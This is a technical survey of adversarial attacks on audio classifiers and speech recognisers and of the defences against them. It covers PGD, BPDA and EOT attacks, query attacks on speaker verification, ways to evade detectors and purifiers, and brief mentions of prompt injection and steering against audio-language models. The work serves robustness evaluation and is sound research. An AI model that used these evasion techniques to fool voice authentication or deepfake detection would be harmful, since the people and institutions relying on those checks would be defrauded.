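# Defending audio classifiers against adversarial examples: detection, adversarial training and input purification compared

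## Audio classifiers, adversarial examples and the three kinds of defence

An audio classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a recording to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by which command word a person spoke or whether the voice belongs to the account holder. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make such a model give a wrong output. In audio, the change is a faint added signal, called the perturbation, which is often too quiet for a listener to notice. In the best-known early case, described in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a speech-to-text network transcribe recordings as phrases they chose. Earlier targeted attacks had only produced phrases that sounded similar to the original recording.

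Defenders try to detect adversarial examples and reject them, train the model on such examples until it resists them (adversarial training), or clean every recording before the model receives it (purification). Comparing these three defences takes some groundwork because researchers test them on different tasks and report the size of an attack in different units.

### From a waveform to a class

Digital audio is a list of sample values. At 16 kHz, a common rate for speech, one second is a list of 16,000 numbers. Some classifiers take those numbers directly. Others first turn them into a picture of the sound by means of the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures how much of each frequency a frame contains:

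X(m, k) = Σ v[n + mH] · w[n] · e^(−j2πkn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

Here v is the waveform, m the frame number, k the frequency bin, N the frame length, H the hop from one frame to the next, and w a window that fades each frame in and out. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, use N = 512 and H = 128. At 16 kHz, each frame covers 32 milliseconds, a new frame starts every 8 milliseconds, and neighbouring bins are 31.25 Hz apart. One second of speech gives 122 full frames, each with 257 distinct frequency bins.

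*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes the remaining steps, which produce the mel spectrogram, a picture of energy over time and frequency in which frequencies are spaced roughly as people hear them. The extraction keeps the magnitude of each complex number X(m, k) and discards its phase. A matrix multiplication then pools the evenly spaced bins into fewer bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The final step takes a logarithm, since people hear loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale. With 80 bands, the second of speech shrinks from 16,000 samples to 122 × 80 = 9,760 values, and nobody can recover the exact waveform from them.

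The classifier, typically a convolutional network of a type first built for images, takes this grid and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. In *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) write the whole process as F(Wave2Mel(x)), where x is the waveform, Wave2Mel is all the steps that turn it into a mel spectrogram, and F is the classifier.

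The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the waveform x, and the system computes F(Wave2Mel(x + δ)). With the frame settings above, almost every sample lies in four overlapping frames, so changing one sample affects four columns of the spectrogram. More important for the attacker, Wave2Mel is differentiable, so someone who has the model's parameters can calculate how a tiny change in each of the 16,000 samples would affect any class score, and therefore whether to raise or lower that sample.

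### The tasks

Recognising speech commands is the simplest case and a frequent testbed. Warden (2018), in *Speech Commands*, chose short everyday words for his dataset, including the digits zero to nine and commands such as "left" and "stop". *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) reports that the dataset holds 105,829 one-second, 16-bit recordings of 35 words. Wu and colleagues use only the ten digits, so a random guess would be right one time in ten.

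Environmental sound classification works the same way but names the source of a noise, such as a siren or a drill. The clips tend to be longer; *Listening to the World Improves Speech Command Recognition* (2017) notes that samples in *UrbanSound8K*, a common dataset, last four seconds. Clip length is relevant to the size of a perturbation, which is discussed later.

In speaker verification, a person claims an identity and the system accepts or rejects the claim. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from speaker identification, which picks the speaker out of a group of enrolled people. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which a network turns the test recording and an earlier enrolment recording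 into two vectors (embeddings), and the system accepts the claim if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The system can go wrong by rejecting the real person or by accepting an impostor, which is the error impersonators want.

Deepfake detection also has two classes, genuine human speech and speech that a machine synthesised or converted. The attacker here starts with a fake that the detector catches and adds a perturbation that raises its "genuine" score above the threshold, which is easier than building a better fake. Because the evidence in this task consists of faint traces of synthesis, any defence that alters the audio can remove those traces along with the perturbation.

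Transcription fits only loosely with the other tasks, because a speech recogniser outputs a sequence of characters or other tokens rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) therefore separates "speech-to-label" from "speech-to-text" attacks, noting that an attacker on a labelling system can only choose among its existing labels. Hussain and colleagues argue that, because the token for each frame also depends on other frames, an attacker who wants a particular sentence must get every time step right, whereas an attack on a classifier only has to change one decision. They therefore expect defences that failed for images to hold up better in transcription. Even if they are right, that advantage would not extend to a classifier such as a ten-word command recogniser.

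### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the whole model, from waveform to output, y the right label and L the loss, the number that training pushes down and that is high when the output is wrong. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A targeted attack minimises L(f(x + δ), y_target) under the same limit to produce one particular wrong answer. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives both forms. When there are only two possible answers, the two forms are equivalent, and Lan and colleagues count every attack on speaker verification as targeted.

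The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and ‖δ‖ is a norm that measures the change. Two norms dominate in audio:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any one sample

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the square root of the sum of squared changes over all samples

Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation δ that fools the classifier, rather than working within a fixed budget. Kayhan and Yan run one alongside their budgeted attacks, and it evades their three undefended detectors in 95% to 100% of cases. Such attacks are better judged by the size of the perturbation than by their success rate.

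Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to solve the budgeted problem. It starts from x₀ = x and repeats one of these updates, which Bai and colleagues give in full:

L∞: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)) )

L2: xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₂ )

The attacker wants to raise J, which is the loss on the right label in an untargeted attack, or minus the loss on the target label in a targeted one. ∇J is its gradient, a list of 16,000 slopes for one second of audio, and α is the step size. In the L∞ version, the attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every sample up or down by α. The projection Π then clips each sample to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. The L2 version keeps the relative sizes of the slopes, so samples with steeper slopes move further. Its projection multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε.

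An attack's step size and step count limit how much of its perturbation budget it can use. For L∞, Bai and colleagues set α = 1 and ε = 30, so a waveform sample needs at least 30 steps to reach the limit, and their ten-step attack leaves at least two thirds of the budget unused. For L2, they take steps of 500 towards a budget of 6,400, which needs at least 13 steps. A defence that does well against ten steps at these settings has therefore been tested on smaller perturbations than the stated budget suggests.

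### What a budget means in sound

Audio files commonly store each sample as a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. Many programs divide by 32,768 and work on a scale from −1 to 1. Papers report budgets on either scale, so a budget of 0.002 in one study can be larger than a budget of 30 in another, because 0.002 converts to about 66 on the 16-bit scale (0.002 × 32,768). The 16-bit scale for Bai and colleagues is inferred from their numbers, but the inference is safe because a change of 30 on the −1 to 1 scale would be far larger than any signal.

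| Study | Task | L∞ budget, −1 to 1 scale | L∞ budget, 16-bit units | L2 budget, 16-bit units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Speaker verification | about 0.0009 | 30 | 6,400 |
| Wu and colleagues | Spoken digits | 0.002 | about 66 | about 8,290 |
| Kayhan and Yan | Deepfake detection | 0.005 | about 164 | 32,768 |
| Hussain and colleagues, tests with an attacker who knows the defence | Transcription | about 0.015 to 0.12 | 500, 1,000 and 4,000 | none |

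The smallest and largest L∞ budgets in the table differ by a factor of more than 130. Hussain and colleagues chose high budgets to find the point at which each defence breaks, and they call 500 "fairly perceptible". The attacks they had collected from earlier work stayed between 100 and 400. They also measure loudness as the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the speech, in decibels. A perturbation of 500 was −29.4 dB in their recordings; for comparison, the background noise of a quiet room is roughly 31 dB below a person talking. A perturbation can be smaller than its budget allows. Against an undefended transcriber, their attack started with a limit of 500, tightened it after each success, and ended at an average of 81, or −45.3 dB.

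The L2 budget needs one more piece of arithmetic. Suppose the attacker changes every sample of a one-second recording by the full 0.002. The L2 norm of that perturbation is

√(16,000 × 0.002²) = 0.002 × √16,000 ≈ 0.253

and 0.253 is exactly the L2 budget that Wu and colleagues use beside their L∞ budget of 0.002. Any perturbation allowed under the L∞ limit is therefore allowed under the L2 limit as well. The reverse does not hold. An L2 attacker may leave most of the recording alone and change 100 samples by 0.025 each, over twelve times the L∞ limit.

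This correspondence depends on the length of the clip, so an L2 figure is hard to interpret without it. Over four seconds, a change of 0.002 in every sample has an L2 norm of about 0.506. Kayhan and Yan's two budgets, 0.005 and 1.0, match for a recording of 2.5 seconds, and Bai and colleagues' budgets match for one of about 2.8 seconds. For longer recordings, the L2 budget is tighter on average.

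Neither norm accounts for how loud the recording is. A perturbation of 66 units may be inaudible under a shouted word but audible in a pause. Many studies therefore also report the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation. Bai and colleagues find averages above 30 dB for their PGD attacks, so the perturbation has less than a thousandth of the power of the speech. This ratio is still a proxy for audibility, and Lan and colleagues regard listening tests with people as the most direct measure.

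### Measures of success and failure

For tasks with labels, the basic measures are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs the model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it gets right after a stated attack. Wu and colleagues' undefended digit classifier has a clean accuracy of 100%, but its robust accuracy at the 0.002 budget is 3% after ten PGD steps and 1% after twenty.

Speaker verification and deepfake detection systems compare a score with a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, so lower is better. Bai and colleagues test a verification system, ECAPA-TDNN, that has an EER of 1.25% on unaltered speech. An L∞ PGD attack raises it to 27.90% after ten steps and 80.60% after two hundred. Random scores would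 give 50%. At 80.60%, the system rejects most genuine claims and accepts most false ones, because false claims now tend to score higher than genuine ones.

The EER can understate how much an attack harms a deployed system, because it is computed at a threshold chosen to balance the error rates after the attack, while a deployed system keeps its original threshold. Kayhan and Yan report both measures for RawGAT-ST, an undefended deepfake detector. At the original threshold, 73.2% of the L∞ attacks succeed, yet the EER under the same attack is only 21.04%. Many attacked fakes probably score just above the old threshold but still below most genuine speech, so a higher threshold would catch them again. For an operator who doesn't change the threshold, the attack success rate is the better measure.

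For transcripts the usual measure is the character error rate (CER). Hussain and colleagues define it as

CER(a, b) = edit distance(a, b) / max(length of a, length of b)

where the edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. "Turn it on" and "turn it off" are two edits apart and the longer has eleven characters, which gives a CER of 0.18. The meaning has reversed and the CER is still low. As a test of whether an untargeted attack has garbled a sentence the measure does better, and Hussain and colleagues count such an attack as successful when the CER exceeds 0.5.

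Detectors of adversarial examples need their own measure because they output an alarm. A common one is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots true alarms against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean recording, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Papers usually report computing time as the real-time factor, which is processing time divided by the length of the recording. At a factor of 0.05, one second of speech takes 50 milliseconds to process.

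### Where the three families act

Detection adds a separate test and leaves the model unchanged. The test computes a suspicion score d(x) and rejects or flags the recording if d(x) exceeds a threshold; otherwise the model's answer stands. Clean recordings are unaffected unless they trigger a false alarm. But Kayhan and Yan object that a detector mostly just decides whether an input is adversarial and gives the model no corrected signal. This limitation matters more to an investigator with a single intercepted phone call than to a voice assistant, which can ask the user to repeat the command.

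Adversarial training works in the model's weights θ. It nests the attack inside the training:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each training batch, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting examples. The extra computation is all in training, and Bai and colleagues point out that it must be repeated for every model one wants to protect. The trained weights also depend on the choice of norm and ε, so the attacks used in training affect which attacks the model can resist.

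Purification alters every input x with a function g before it reaches the model f, so the model computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The function g may apply a simple filter, add noise, or rebuild clean audio with a diffusion model, which is a generative model trained to remove noise step by step. The owner of a pretrained model can add g without changing its weights. However, g also processes clean recordings, and any damage it does to them lowers clean accuracy or raises the EER.

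The same operation can be used for detection or purification. Hussain and colleagues convert a recording to a mel spectrogram and back, which disturbs an adversarial perturbation more than it disturbs speech. A system can then detect an attack by comparing the transcripts from before and after the conversion, or purify the input by keeping only the new transcript. They mainly use the conversion for detection, though they also check how much of the original sentence it recovers.

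Results for the three kinds of defence are not always directly comparable. A detector's AUC of 0.97, for example, is not on the same scale as a purified classifier's robust accuracy of 84%. Comparing all three requires fixing the detector's threshold and counting outcomes. An adversarial example is harmless if the detector rejects it, and a failure if it gets past the detector and fools the model. Each clean recording that the detector rejects also counts against it, just as misclassified clean recordings count against the other two kinds of defence.

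## What the attacker knows, and how a defence is tested

The same defence can stop nearly every attack or nearly none, depending on what the attacker knows about it. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) calls an attacker white-box if they have the model's architecture, parameters and training data, black-box if they see only its outputs, and grey-box if they have something in between. These labels don't cover what the attacker knows about the defence, which may have its own settings and random numbers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) instead list what the attacker may have: the architecture, the weights, the training method and data, the exact random values or only their distribution, and permission to query the system. They think a convincing test should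 grant at least the architecture, the training method and queries. Their study is about images, but the methods carry over to audio because they don't depend on what the input numbers represent.

Most tests on audio assume one of four attackers. The first can only send queries, the second has a substitute model, the third has the target model but doesn't know about the defence, and the fourth has both the target model and the defence.

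### From queries to full knowledge

PGD needs the gradient of the loss, which an attacker without the model's parameters cannot compute. They can estimate it if the system returns scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, did this with FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition. At each step it makes 50 copies of the current recording, adds faint random noise to each, and asks the system to score them all. The estimate is

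∇J(x) ≈ (1 / mσ) · Σ J(x + σuⱼ) · uⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, m

where J is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, uⱼ is a noise signal, σ = 0.001 its strength and m = 50. The noises come in opposite pairs, u and −u, so each pair contributes its direction u, weighted by how much J differs between the two copies. Twenty-five directions are very few for a recording with tens of thousands of samples, and each estimate is rough. The attack keeps only the signs, takes a small step and estimates again. It must also find the system's hidden acceptance threshold, which it does by raising the score in increments until the system first accepts.

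FAKEBOB succeeded in 99% of attempts to pass as a chosen speaker on two open-source systems, with a budget of 0.002 on the −1 to 1 scale. It needed an average of 38 steps (about 1,900 queries) on one system and 86 steps (about 4,300 queries) on the other. On Talentedsoft, a commercial system, all 100 attempts succeeded, with an average of at most 2,500 queries. The attack depends on a service that returns scores and allows thousands of queries with nearly identical recordings.

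This attacker does not need to know that a defence exists. If the defence processes the audio before it reaches the model, the scores already reflect the defence, so the gradient estimated from them accounts for both. Chen and colleagues tried four defences borrowed from speech recognition. Local smoothing slowed the attack but did not make it less successful, and lowering the sampling rate had no effect on speed or success. They judged the other two unsuitable.

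Some services return only a decision. The attacker can then make adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the real one. Chen and colleagues allowed a budget of 0.05 for this, 25 times the earlier one. All the examples transferred between systems of the same type that differed in one setting. Between 34% and 68% transferred from a system built on Gaussian mixtures, an older statistical method, to nine others, and 5% transferred in one reverse direction. Against Microsoft Azure's speaker identification, 26 of 100 examples worked. Azure's verification service refused 190 of 200 as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report this as 10% success, though it is 0.5% of the recordings they sent. In the examples sent to the identification service, the speech had only about five times the power of the perturbation,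 compared with more than a thousand times in the query attack. A simple noise check could therefore block many of these examples, at the risk of refusing real customers who call from a busy street.

An attacker may also know only part of a large model. An audio-language model joins an audio encoder to a language model. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) steered the answers of one such model, Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, without access to its language model. They trained a single perturbation that works across recordings and speakers. If a developer builds on a public encoder, keeping the rest of the system secret may not help much.

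Hussain and colleagues call an attacker who has the model but ignores the defence "zero-knowledge", and they regard surviving this attacker as the bare minimum. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that is made after the defence is completely specified and uses everything the threat model allows the attacker to know. If the defender then changes the defence, it has to be tested again. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker did not try hard enough.

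### What each kind of defence takes for granted

A detector assumes that the attacker does not also optimise against it, or must pay an audible price for doing so. An attacker who knows the suspicion score d and the alarm threshold τ can add a penalty to the objective:

maximise J(x + δ) − λ · max( d(x + δ) − τ, 0 ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much priority the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If fooling the model and staying below the detection threshold require different changes to δ, the attacker needs a larger perturbation to do both, and it is useful to measure how much larger. Sometimes the two goals hardly conflict. For example, attackers completely defeated temporal-dependency detection once they included its check in their loss.

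An attack can evade a detector without being designed to. Athalye and colleagues examined an image detector that measures how far an input lies from its neighbours. The attack ignored the detector, but the detector still missed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. Catching examples that barely fool the classifier is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

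Adversarial training assumes that the defender knows the norm and the budget in advance. It has held up well within those limits. Athalye and colleagues could not push the best-known version below its claimed accuracy, and it kept 47% on a set of small images at its training budget. They caution that training only on L∞ examples gives limited protection when the attacker measures the change differently. Attackers of audio classifiers have a practical reason to do so, because L∞ poorly predicts what people hear.

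Purification relies on the perturbation being more fragile than the speech, so that the function g destroys the perturbation but leaves the speech intelligible. This is often true of perturbations optimised for f alone. But an attacker can instead optimise for f(g(x)) to find a perturbation that survives g. Protecting clean accuracy makes this easier, because g must then return clean speech almost unchanged, and a function that changes its input very little is easy to approximate.

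### When the gradient misleads

Suppose a purifier rounds every 16-bit sample to the nearest multiple of 256. The rounding function is a staircase, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jumps. The gradient through it is therefore zero, so PGD never changes the input, and measured robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. The model is no safer, though, because an attacker with a budget of 66 units can still push about half of the samples over a rounding edge if the values are spread evenly, and each of those samples then changes by 256 after rounding.

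Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients. It occurs when a defence includes steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding, when random choices change the gradient on every run, or when a long chain of computations makes the gradient almost zero or extremely large. They examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, all presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly.

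Their remedy for missing slopes is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient backwards. For a purifier with g(x) ≈ x, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose slope is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attacker rounds the recording, computes the slopes at the rounded version, and applies them to the unrounded one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. The forward pass must use the real defence. In the paper's experiments, the attack was much weaker or failed when the substitute was used in both passes, because it was optimised against the substitute instead of the deployed defence.

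PixelDefend is an image purifier that rebuilds its input with a generative model. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack and thought that attacking the whole system was impractical, but BPDA cut the accuracy to 9%. Another defence, which combined adversarial training with encoding pixel values as rows of ones and zeros, had a reported accuracy of 80%. BPDA cut this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The developers had trained the model against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the training did less to prepare it for a stronger one.

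Random defences need expectation over transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a new random change t on each run, the gradient from one run describes only that draw. The attacker averages over k draws instead:

∇ₓ E[ J(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ J(tᵢ(x)), summed over i = 1, …, k

One defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and an attack that sampled this randomness ten times per step brought its accuracy to 0%. Another defence resized and padded images at random. Its developers attacked it with a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, found 32.8% accuracy, and called a broader attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns at every step and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. A diffusion purifier runs a network repeatedly and also adds fresh noise,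 so a fair test has to deal with both problems.

### Reading a robustness claim

Many audio papers report a single robust accuracy, and its worth depends on the attack behind it. These checks catch most of the weak ones:

- Did the attacker take gradients through the whole defence? If they attacked the bare model and only afterwards passed the recordings through the purifier or detector, the result describes an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. If the defence has steps without a useful slope, look for BPDA or an attack that needs no gradient.
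- If the defence is random, how many draws did the attacker average at each step? One is too few, and a good paper shows that using more no longer helps.
- Were there enough iterations? Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, and they reject artificial caps on the attacker's computing. Accuracy should have levelled off by the last step, which ten steps were too few to achieve in the tests by Bai and colleagues.
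- Does success rise with the budget? With no limit at all, the attacker could replace the recording with a different one, so success should approach 100%. If it stalls below that, the attack is stuck.
- How many recordings did the authors test? A robust accuracy of 84% on 100 recordings has a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points either way; on 1,000 it is a little over 2. On small samples, a five-point lead over a rival defence may be chance.

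Athalye and colleagues list three further warning signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a query attack beats a white-box attack, or random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Attack success that stalls at larger budgets, or with no limit at all, brings the total to five, and researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the signs do not cover every case, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Failing a check is good evidence of a problem, but passing all five is much weaker evidence that a defence is sound.

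When a paper tests several attacks, the fair figure for robust accuracy counts a recording as safe only if it survives every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on half of the recordings, but on opposite halves. Reported separately, each leaves 50% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can try both leaves 0%. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of the field, also ask authors to report clean and robust accuracy under equal budgets and to state the query limit in black-box tests.

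### Hiding the perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used a model of hearing like the one in MP3 compression to put perturbations where listeners would not hear them. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), by Qin, Carlini and colleagues, developed the idea in attacks on Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser.

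They divide the recording into windows of 128 milliseconds and find the peaks in each spectrum that are loud enough to mask their neighbours. From these peaks and the quietest sound a person can hear, they compute a masking threshold θ(k) for every frequency bin k. The attack then adds a penalty to its loss:

average over k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 )

where p(k) is the level of the perturbation in decibels. Energy below the threshold costs nothing. Optimising everything at once proved difficult, so the attack first finds a small perturbation under an L∞ limit that produces the target sentence. It then drops the limit and reshapes the perturbation until it lies below the threshold as far as possible.

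All 1,000 test recordings produced their target sentences. In a listening test, people heard noise in 23% of these recordings and 19% of clean ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. They heard noise in 66% of recordings made with the earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. The attack did less well in direct comparisons, where listeners judged a clean recording and its adversarial version identical 76% of the time, against 85% when they heard the same clean recording twice.

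The final perturbation has no L∞ limit, so it can exceed the budget used in adversarial training and still be harder to hear than a perturbation within that budget. The trained model's measured robustness is therefore little evidence of how well it resists such an attack. More recently, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shapes its perturbations to sound like natural room echo, which a listener may notice but not find suspicious.

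### Through a loudspeaker

An attacker who cannot send a file has to play the audio aloud. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone then alter every sample, and the room adds echoes. An attack that ignores these changes usually fails. When Qin and colleagues passed their masked recordings through simulated rooms, none produced its target sentence.

EOT, used above against random defences, also works for rooms. Qin and colleagues averaged the loss over 1,000 simulated rooms and tested the results in 100 others. The attack's success rate rose to 63%, or 65% when the perturbation was allowed to be slightly larger. In the same test rooms, Lingvo transcribed only 31% of clean recordings without an error, although its error rate per word was about the same for clean and adversarial recordings. This is a problem for purification, because the perturbation here was no more fragile than the speech.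 However, making the perturbation this robust also made it audible, and every listener judgement of these recordings reported noise. A masking step reduced that to 83% of judgements, but it also lowered the attack's success rate to about 50%. Qin and colleagues did not play the recordings through a real loudspeaker.

*Imperio* (2019) attacked a recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model. The attack worked in different rooms, over distances of metres, and even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. Optimising over simulated rooms produced more robust adversarial examples than using measurements of real ones, so an attacker does not need to have visited the room, and keeping its layout secret offers little protection.

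Chen and colleagues modelled no rooms at all and simply made the FAKEBOB perturbation stronger, leaving the speech with only about six times its power. In a quiet room, their attack on an open-source identification system fell off with distance:

| Distance from loudspeaker to microphone | Attacks that succeeded | Genuine speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 m | 100% | 0% |
| 2 m | 70% | 5% |
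| 4 m | 40% | 10% |
| 8 m | 10% | 32% |

Background white noise at 75 dB cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but the system then rejected 97% of genuine speakers. At that level the noise masks the voice as well as the perturbation, so any defence based on added noise needs a level that masks the perturbation but leaves the voice recognisable. Against Azure, 70% of the recordings worked through the loudspeaker, but Chen and colleagues had selected only those that already worked as files. If 26% transfer as files and 70% of those also work through the loudspeaker, about 18% of all attempts succeed.

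In their listening test, 85% of answers reported noise in examples that worked over the air, compared with 11% for the originals, but the test used only three such examples. Hussain and colleagues describe a later attack, *Devil's Whisper*, that hid commands in music, where listeners expect extra sound. It succeeded with 98% of its target commands on popular voice assistants, but they note that volume, distance and loudspeaker brand could each make it fail. The distances in the table come from a 2019 test on a kind of speaker recognition that neural networks have largely replaced, so they may not hold for current systems.

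### Why transcription attacks transfer badly

An attacker with only a substitute model is unlikely to make the target model output a particular sentence. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reports more than 17,000 adversarial examples made on one DeepSpeech model, none of which worked on nine others. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites the same failure between models that differ only in their random training seed. Attacks often fail to transfer even when the target transcript is almost the same as the original. In *SoK* (2020), the target was the model's second most likely transcript, and quiet perturbations transferred in 6.5% of cases and louder ones in 40%.

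*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) offers an explanation for why targeted attacks transfer poorly between speech recognition models. A targeted attack on a ten-class image model aims at one of ten answers. With a vocabulary of 170,000 words, there are about 10²⁶ possible five-word sequences, and the more precise the target, the less likely a second model is to produce it. For comparison, *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites targeted image attacks that transferred to three models at rates of 40%, 24% and 11%. If the explanation is right, anyone defending a classifier with only a few classes should not rely on weak transfer.

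The protection also has limits for transcribers. With more robust perturbations, the attack in the 2021 study transferred for five of ten commands. *Watch What You Pretrain For* reports targeted examples that transfer among self-supervised models, which first learn from unlabelled speech. An attacker who only wants to ruin the transcript has an easier task, and most of the 2026 evidence concerns this case.

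*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that attacks transferred substantially among self-supervised models that assign a token to each short frame of audio, but that none transferred from them to Whisper, OpenAI's transcriber, which generates text one token at a time. Four attacks left Whisper's word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its value on clean speech. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested transfer from a small Whisper model to larger and smaller versions and to frame-by-frame models. Most existing attacks transferred poorly between the two families. A new attack transferred better by altering speech features and rebuilding the audio from them, instead of adding a signal to the waveform. Differences in architecture therefore stop many current attacks, but a defender cannot assume that they will stop new ones.

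Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, observes that attacks on Whisper generally need a new perturbation for each recording. One exception, from earlier work, is a short audio snippet that makes the transcript end too soon whatever the speaker says.

*TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that perturbations made on a public speech recogniser work on privately fine-tuned versions of it almost as well as perturbations made with access to the private weights. Anyone who deploys a fine-tuned version should therefore test its defence against an attacker who has the public model, even if they never release their own.

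## Detection by altering the audio and comparing outputs

One way to detect an adversarial example is to run the model on both the recording as received and a slightly altered copy, and to flag the recording if the two outputs differ too much. Ordinary speech can lose its highest frequencies or gain a little hiss and still produce nearly the same transcript, because the speech in the training data varied in similar ways. But an attacker keeps the adversarial perturbation as quiet as possible, so a small change to the samples often undoes its effect.

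This fragility also appears in some tests of newer systems. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that noise reduction stopped every attack played through a loudspeaker and recorded by an iPhone, but that attacks sent as files still worked 70% of the time.

Hussain and colleagues write the rule behind their detector, WaveGuard, as

d( C(x), C(g(x)) ) > t

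where C is the transcriber, g the alteration, d the character error rate and t the alarm threshold. One of their adversarial examples makes DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, output "browse to evil dot com". After a filter has altered the recording, the output is "srown to withe cot gom". Turning "browse" into "srown" takes three edits, "evil" into "withe" takes five, and the last two words take one each. That makes ten edits between two transcripts of 22 characters, so the CER is 10/22, or 0.45. The threshold for this filter is 0.32, and the detector raises an alarm. The clean version of the recording gives the same sentence before and after filtering, so its CER is 0. The filter did not recover what the speaker really said, but detection only needs the two transcripts to disagree.

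### Temporal dependency

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, cut the recording short. Their detector transcribes only the opening part and compares the result with the same number of characters from the start of the full transcript. For one ordinary recording, the full transcript begins "then good bye said the rats" and the first half alone gives "then good bye said the raps". That is one edit in 27 characters, a character error rate (CER) of 0.04. When an attack made the full recording transcribe as "hey google", the first half alone gave "he is", which differs from "hey g" by three edits in five characters, a CER of 0.6.

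The idea is that a recogniser uses context from the whole recording, and the attack adjusts all the samples together to produce one phrase. Without the later samples, the opening no longer produces its share of that phrase. Yang and colleagues tested this on DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using 50 recordings each from Common Voice, which volunteers recorded, and LibriSpeech, which comes from audiobooks. Cutting the recordings at the halfway point gave an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, compared with 0.712 and 0.645 for a small neural network trained directly to separate clean from adversarial recordings.

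The researchers also tried to break their own detector. Perturbing only the opening of a recording worked in 2% of cases. Perturbing the opening and the rest separately and then joining them failed, because the recogniser transcribed the joined recording differently. In one case, it transcribed the parts as "this is an" and "adversarial example", but the joined recording as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift".

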